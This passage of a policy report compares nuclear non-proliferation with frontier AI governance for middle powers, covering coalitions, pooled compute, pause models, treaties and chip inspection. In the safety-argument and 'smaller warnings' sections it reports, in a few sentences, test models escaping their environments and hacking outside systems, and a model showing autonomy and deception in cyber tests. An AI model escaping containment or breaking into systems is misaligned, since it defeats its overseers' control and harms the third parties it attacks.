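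Canada, Sweden and Switzerland would bring little pressure of their own to the coalition. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, as the British research institute Chatham House points out, so a coalition without the Netherlands would be much weaker whatever the three countries did.

Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what it would take to affect American development from outside, but he thinks their plan is impossible to sell. By his account, it involves threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, offers members no way to back down, and richly rewards whoever defects. Defection is the most serious problem, because the first member to leave could regain its American models and sell the United States what the others were withholding. The coalition would therefore have to police its own members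 while confronting Washington.

### A shared frontier programme

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that countries like Sweden have two bad options. They can adopt foreign frontier models and depend on the governments that control them, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose instead that mid-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", pool compute, energy, talent and data. A small group would start by sharing costs, access and the main decisions, and other countries would join later.

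The plan relies on distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model. Until recently a developer had to put all the chips in one place, where they drew more power than any single European site could supply. A RAND report that one of the two co-wrote finds that the techniques have matured rapidly since 2023. The two acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that pooling chips does not increase the total number available.

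Even if Europe pooled all its compute, it would have only a tenth of the American total, and companies and researchers already use much of what it has. Chatham House expects that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader". However, several American companies share the larger total and use much of it to serve customers, so a partnership that concentrated a large part of Europe's compute on one model might come closer to a single American company than the totals suggest. European governments would have to agree to do this, and they still compete over where to put data centres.

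Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue for a partnership on safety grounds. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Members of a partnership would have a say in how it trained and tested its models, whereas a government that merely buys access has none. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that this would not automatically make the partnership put safety first. A developer that started behind its rivals would also be tempted to hurry.

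Sweden would contribute the electricity, researchers and finance listed in the plan. Canada could offer Cohere and the computing infrastructure it has promised to build, and Switzerland could offer Alps, the supercomputer in Lugano on which Apertus was trained, and the team that trained it. All three would have to share control over models they helped to pay for. Canada would also be outside most of the European institutions the plan relies on to move people and money across borders.

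If the programme worked, the three countries would for the first time share in a frontier capability that they could later give up. The programme might also conflict with the treaty. In principle a state could join both by building frontier models that stopped short of superintelligence. But inspectors would need a limit they could check, and a cautious limit might rule out the models the partnership wanted to build.

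### Importing frontier AI and preparing for its effects

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to steer frontier development. His main example of failure is the EU's AI Act, which was supposed to change how American companies build their models. Its enforcement has been delayed repeatedly, and he expects a company facing a burdensome rule would get Washington to intervene. He argues that such laws worked best when officials could negotiate them quietly, which they can no longer do now that governments see AI as central to their power.

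He wants middle powers to prepare for AI that others build by strengthening their defences against criminals and hostile states that use it, and by planning for an economy in which work and revenue move to American companies. The American government could tax those companies and redistribute the money, but Sweden or Canada could do much less. He believes a middle power that first became stronger might then be able to influence AI development.

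He warns that suppliers of imported AI might raise prices, ration access when computing power is short, or cut a country off completely. To guard against the first two risks, he recommends using several suppliers and signing government-backed agreements that tie new data centres to guaranteed access. To prepare for a complete cut-off, he recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a less advanced developer in a close ally as a fallback.

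The June order was a small version of the third risk. Customers with several suppliers could have switched, but Leicht's approach protects them less if all the suppliers are American, because one government can restrict them all. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. The fallback is therefore probably the most valuable part of his advice.

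Under this plan Canada would treat Cohere as insurance, not as a route to the frontier. Leicht warns that governments that invest in a national champion struggle to admit failure and keep waiting while the money runs out. Ottawa has some protection against this because it will pay for its stake in stages and require regular reports, but the official announcement presents Cohere as a future leader. Sweden could offer electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access. Switzerland could keep using Apertus for confidential work and buy stronger models for the rest. Leicht expects all three to fail at building frontier AI anyway, so the plan would not require them to renounce anything.

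### Partial capacity

Brookings agrees that middle powers cannot compete across the whole industry, but it wants them to build more than Leicht does. Under its approach, "modular sovereignty", countries would control the parts of AI that matter most to them and accept depending on others for the rest. It sees the best opening in AI for robots, factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It thinks the case for another general-purpose model is weaker, since Chinese developers give away nearly comparable ones.

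The money would come largely from government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, while the EU and its members have offered up to 10 billion euros of public money for large AI data centres. Most public purchasing has little to do with AI, so the larger figure overstates what the plan could draw on. If governments committed a fixed share of purchases in certain fields, companies could borrow against the orders, much as Airbus did. Brookings itself estimates a need for several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

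Washington might object. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an AI statement with the United States. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, rules out "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings expects that the United States might also attach conditions to chip exports or use security ties to discourage members. Sweden could face this choice because the EU has joined Pax Silica. Canada would find pressure over security particularly hard to resist.

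The group Brookings proposes would start with Japan, South Korea and Europe. Brookings names Canada and the Nordic countries as possible later members but does not mention Switzerland. Each member would commit part of its public purchasing for a set period, open its tenders to suppliers from the other members, and receive access in proportion to its contribution. Members could still buy from American and Chinese companies but would have less freedom to choose the cheapest supplier. Brookings also doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each can change the balance. That doubt would apply to Canada's C$1.6 billion stake in Cohere.

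## Which causes of nuclear restraint have a counterpart in AI

Canada, Sweden and Switzerland have no frontier model to give up, so the nuclear precedent matters more for states that could build one now or after a few years of effort. Writers on AI disagree about whether those states can learn anything from it.

### The case for the precedent

Jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as the atomic bomb, but they spread around the world and the bomb did not. Robichaud, in Asterisk, attributes this mainly to choice. The knowledge of how to build a bomb got out early, and even countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, could build one if they were willing to pay for it. Most others weighed the advantages and disadvantages, decided against it and kept to their decision. Robichaud argues that a technology is not inevitable just because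 it is possible. This is a reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2019 paraphrased the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible".

Sweden, which let the option lapse after twenty years of research, is good evidence for his view. Canada is weaker evidence, because nobody in its government seems to have wanted a bomb.

Robichaud thinks weak early rules on AI are no reason to despair. Strict inspections came about thirty years after the NPT, following two shocks, India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. After the Indian test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and the motive to go nuclear, but only three countries have built a bomb since. He advises regulators to look for the choke point, and he expects that for AI it will be compute, because outsiders can find and watch large clusters of chips.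 He hopes for a norm of caution about AI that could escape human control or improve itself, but he does not want to stop all AI development.

States that already had the bomb showed much less restraint. Robichaud acknowledges that the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended. This seriously limits the comparison with AI, because the most capable models come from the countries already in the lead. The precedent suggests that many states may stay out of a race, but it gives little reason to expect the leaders to slow down.

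### The case against

Robichaud makes some of the critics' points himself. He compares AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when scientists could see that harm was possible but not what form it would take. The IAEA can do its job because people agree on what a safe reactor is and which activities lead towards a bomb. There is no such agreement about AI, and safety researchers worry as much about civilian systems as military ones.

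*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that nuclear technology has one use that dominates world politics, while AI has uses in every part of the economy. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, so a group of suppliers can keep them from others, and AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones to China, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and anyone can copy a trained model. The commentary adds that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

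The last objection probably weakens the comparison with Sweden the most. Swedish politicians could agree not to build a bomb because everyone knew what counted as building one. If AI's value is a matter of degree, a government that wants to hold back has no obvious place to stop.

The role of private industry is another difference. Eoin McNamara notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Finnish briefing paper, that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons, whereas companies drive AI. He adds that Washington hesitates to impose strict regulation on those companies because it wants to stay ahead.

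In Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, building a bomb required the government to act, so postponing the decision, refusing a budget or never raising the subject was enough to prevent one. Companies can train frontier models without approval or money from parliament, so the same inaction would let the work go ahead. A state giving up frontier AI would have to make a deliberate decision, which Swedish and Swiss ministers spent years avoiding on nuclear weapons.

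*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, who also co-wrote the Uppsala proposal for a shared frontier programme, found these objections throughout the literature, as well as objections about the speed of AI development and the lack of any consensus like the one after Hiroshima. She replies that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study the precedent, but it doesn't give us reason to expect AI restraint.

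Critics overstate Hiroshima's role in nuclear restraint, at least in the early years. The bombing in August 1945 made Swiss and Swedish officers more interested in the weapon, and Swedish opinion turned against it only after years of campaigning. Restraint on AI may therefore not need a comparable disaster to begin, and a disaster that showed AI's power might make some governments want it more.

AI has had smaller warnings. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that in July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber tests. The UK's AI Security Institute said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. This may persuade specialists, but it is unlikely to move the public the way pictures of a ruined city did.

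The critics also overstate the gap between peaceful nuclear work and weapons work, since Swedish planners relied on the overlap. But a country that wanted a bomb eventually needed a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and inspectors knew what to look for. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series of blog posts co-written by Sophia Hatz, points out that AI has no equivalent of "weapons-grade" material.

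### Protection and supply

The American nuclear umbrella helped keep Canada, and later Sweden, from wanting a bomb. The closest counterpart in AI is access to an ally's models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that a private company grants Europe's access to Mythos, and that a foreign government licenses it and can revoke it. This access did offer a form of protection, because users could fix their own software before attackers struck.

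The comparison with the nuclear umbrella is a loose inference. A country can benefit from an ally's nuclear weapons without handling them, but it must use AI itself to benefit, so it needs a continuing supply. A broken nuclear promise would also come to light only in a war, whereas a supplier can cut off a model in peacetime, as customers learned in June. Such interruptions probably push allies towards building their own models faster than doubts about an untested guarantee push them towards building their own weapons.

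Allies may also want a promise that the leading state will not turn its AI against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could promise adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since they might otherwise start a war to stop it from getting such AI. One difficulty is that the promise would have to bind a much stronger country later, when a penalty that looks large now might seem trivial. The people who make the promise can also leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest think adversaries would be easier to reassure if they doubted that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage.

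They were not writing about allies, but the second difficulty troubled Canadians and Swedes in 2026, when the alliance was the same but the American president was different. The first might trouble them more, because a country with a decisive lead in AI might need its allies less, whereas the Soviet threat gave Washington a lasting reason to protect them during the Cold War.

Conditional supply has a clearer counterpart in AI. Sweden lost the Marviken reactor as a source of plutonium for weapons because it used cheap American fuel, which came with inspections. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar bargain, modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits. As Hatz summarizes the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly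 restrict essential inputs to states outside the arrangement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" built on existing export controls, and an international agency to monitor national rules.

Canada, Sweden and Switzerland would find conditions on advanced chips harder to escape than Sweden found conditions on uranium. Sweden had its own ore and could have done without American fuel at a higher cost. According to AI Frontiers, firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the supply of advanced chips, so none of the three countries has a domestic substitute. But the commentary predicts that Chinese companies will catch up in time, and buyers could then choose a supplier with different conditions.

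A supplier's power over a buyer also depends on what it sells. A reactor needs regular refuelling, whereas chips keep working for years after the sale. Access to a model over the internet is more like fuel because the supplier can cut it off at any time, which is also why buyers distrust it.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* concludes that the program helped create the IAEA but in some cases sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. India's use of a Canadian reactor shows how that could happen. A similar bargain over AI would be harder to check, because nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe.

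### Money, opponents and delay

Competing demands on the budget weakened the case for a bomb in both Sweden and Switzerland. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, make much the same argument about AI. They cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and a decade of investment, when governments are already struggling to pay for defence. They call building fully sovereign models from scratch untenable.

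Cost strongly restrains middle powers but only weakly restrains the leading AI companies, which can draw on private investors and paying customers. A bomb had only one possible buyer, the state, and its finance ministry could refuse to fund it. The restraint could also weaken with time, because a country that cannot afford a frontier model can often afford one that matches the frontier of a year or two earlier.

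Public opposition to frontier AI has fewer advantages than opposition to the bomb had in Sweden. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that public support for limits looks plausible in the United States and Britain, where there are polls, but that data for most countries are sparse. Swedish campaigners knew whom to persuade and when, because the governing party's board had to agree on a policy and parliament had to approve the money. Opponents of a private AI model would have to get a new law passed, against the wishes of people who use AI every day. They would also have less time than the roughly eight years Swedish opinion took to turn against the bomb.

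Eoin McNamara is more hopeful about norms. He thinks the taboo around nuclear weapons shows how governments could stigmatise dangerous uses of AI, and that expert warnings can help, as they did after 1945. But he notes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists on government nuclear programmes were. The Swedish record supports this. Jan Prawitz could move from FOA, which had researched a bomb, to the Swedish disarmament delegation and remain a government expert, whereas an AI researcher who makes a similar move may have to give up a job and shares in the company.

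Postponement is harder to carry over, because a middle power that stops training AI models loses ground while others continue.

If the leading powers stopped together, nobody would fall behind, but the longer they waited, the faster a cheater could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At first, a follower that kept going would need 12 months to reach a leader that had stopped, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it slows down as it catches up. But both sides keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. After two years, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.74 months, leaving the leader less than half the original time to notice and respond.

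In Gan's model, a pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. In his example, that lasts 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not work even at the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The more believable result is that a pause becomes harder to sustain over time as countries gain chips, because a country with more chips can resume faster. A treaty that also limited the number of chips should slow or stop this, though that would be a much larger concession.

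Some proposals try to postpone only the dangerous part of AI development. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* discusses "if-then commitments", under which development continues until tests find a capability that the parties agreed in advance to treat as a trigger. These commitments are a weaker form of delay than Erlander's formula, because those who want to stop have to show that tests have found such a capability. Under Erlander's formula, anyone who wanted the bomb had to reopen the question.

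Finke recommends a fixed pause while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. He warns that developers who expect the limits to end may spend the time preparing to restart. Sweden's defence research institute, FOA, did something similar when it commissioned plans for a plutonium factory under the label of protection research.

### Treaties and inspection

The NPT mostly recorded choices that Canada, Sweden and Switzerland had already made, but it still gave other governments useful information. When Sweden signed in 1968, they learned that a country a few years from a bomb did not intend to build one. They would learn little from a Swedish promise not to train a frontier model on its own.

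A promise not to host other people's AI training would mean more, because Sweden has cheap low-carbon electricity and Canada is expanding its data centres. This is an inference, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) supports it by noting that any real agreement between the United States and China would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

The leading powers would first have to want a treaty on AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that early nuclear control failed because the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control after the war, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what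 stability in AI would be.

Inspection has the closest counterpart in AI, with compute in place of fissile material. Daley, of Western University in Canada, considers a case where the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computation. Large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so they are fairly easy to detect. But the same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who check the size of a run may also learn how a company trains its models and how quickly a state can mobilise its computers.

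A government that fears spying will limit access, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then demand more access. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that Sweden and Switzerland joined that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

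Compute is also a less stable measure than plutonium. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs hardly changes, but better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by using more computation to answer questions, without a new training run. He still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. She also cites Baker, who thinks the difficulties could be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

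Inspection can be useful without catching every violation. Swedish planners gave up on the Marviken reactor partly because they could hardly have hidden a switch to natural uranium. A government that could not hide a large training run might decide against one for the same reason. But Sweden already had other reasons for restraint by then, and Daley warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

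| Cause of nuclear restraint | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by a stronger state | Access to an ally's models | Inference from the access that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe |
| Supply on conditions | Chips for states that accept limits | O'Keefe and Belfield; the contrast with Swedish uranium is inference |
| Rival claims on the budget | Sovereign AI competing with defence | Inference from the cost that Ward-Jackson and McBride cite |
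| Public opposition | Campaigns for legal limits | Eoin McNamara on norms; the contrast with Swedish campaigners is inference |
| Postponement | A joint pause or agreed triggers | Gan on pauses; the contrast with Erlander is inference |
| A treaty that records choices | A promise not to train or host frontier models | Inference |
| Inspection of a scarce input | Monitoring chips and data centres | Robichaud and Daley; the Marviken example is inference |

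### Could an AI treaty allow a threshold state?

For almost twenty years, a Swiss committee studied how the country could build a bomb. The work cost very little and was allowed under the NPT. In a hypothetical AI counterpart, a treaty limits the computation anyone can use to train a model, and Switzerland wants to be able to build frontier AI if the treaty collapses. The reasoning about this case extends published estimates further than the people who made them did.

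The closest counterpart is Ward-Jackson and McBride's "AI latency", an idea they borrow from nuclear strategy and illustrate with Japan. European countries would not compete at the frontier, but they would keep the staff, data and shared computers to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They would practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as Singapore does in its SEA-LION programme. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride are worried about a supplier cutting Europe off, but the preparations for a treaty collapsing would be much the same.

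Downloaded models would keep a country close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's combined index of test results, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released the previous November.

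The estimate is rough, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone is almost 11 points wide, which is more than the average gap. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills as of October 2026. Even seven months is short compared with the years that Sweden or Switzerland would have needed to build a bomb.

A government with a downloaded model would have a finished product, unlike the Swiss committee, which had studies but no fissile material. It might not know how to train the next model, though, and would depend on foreign companies continuing to publish theirs. A treaty might well stop them from publishing, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

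The hedge would also go out of date. The Swiss committee met about once every nine months. If it had picked the best open model, then four months behind the frontier, at one meeting, that model would have been 13 months behind by the next, assuming the frontier kept moving. Hedging in AI would therefore require a permanent laboratory that keeps training and adapting models, as Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend. That would cost far more than the Swiss committee did, though presumably much less than $300 billion.

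Whether the treaty could tolerate such a laboratory depends partly on who joins. If the United States and China stayed out and continued, members would need ever larger training runs to keep their hedges useful, and would eventually reach the treaty's limit. If the leaders joined and stopped, the hedges would stay useful but become more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Other members would have only that long to detect and respond to a breakout.

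A treaty could still allow hedging if it treated knowledge and compute separately. Inspectors would have to count chips, but studies, tests of published models and small training runs would pose little danger in a country without the chips to go further, just as the Swiss studies posed little danger without a plant to make fissile material.

Finke recommends that treaty members give four months' notice before they leave, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If the treaty collapsed, a Swiss laboratory without spare chips would have to buy and house them before it could train a model. A country that already had the data centre could start training at once, so other members would have good reason to see its threshold committee as preparation to leave.
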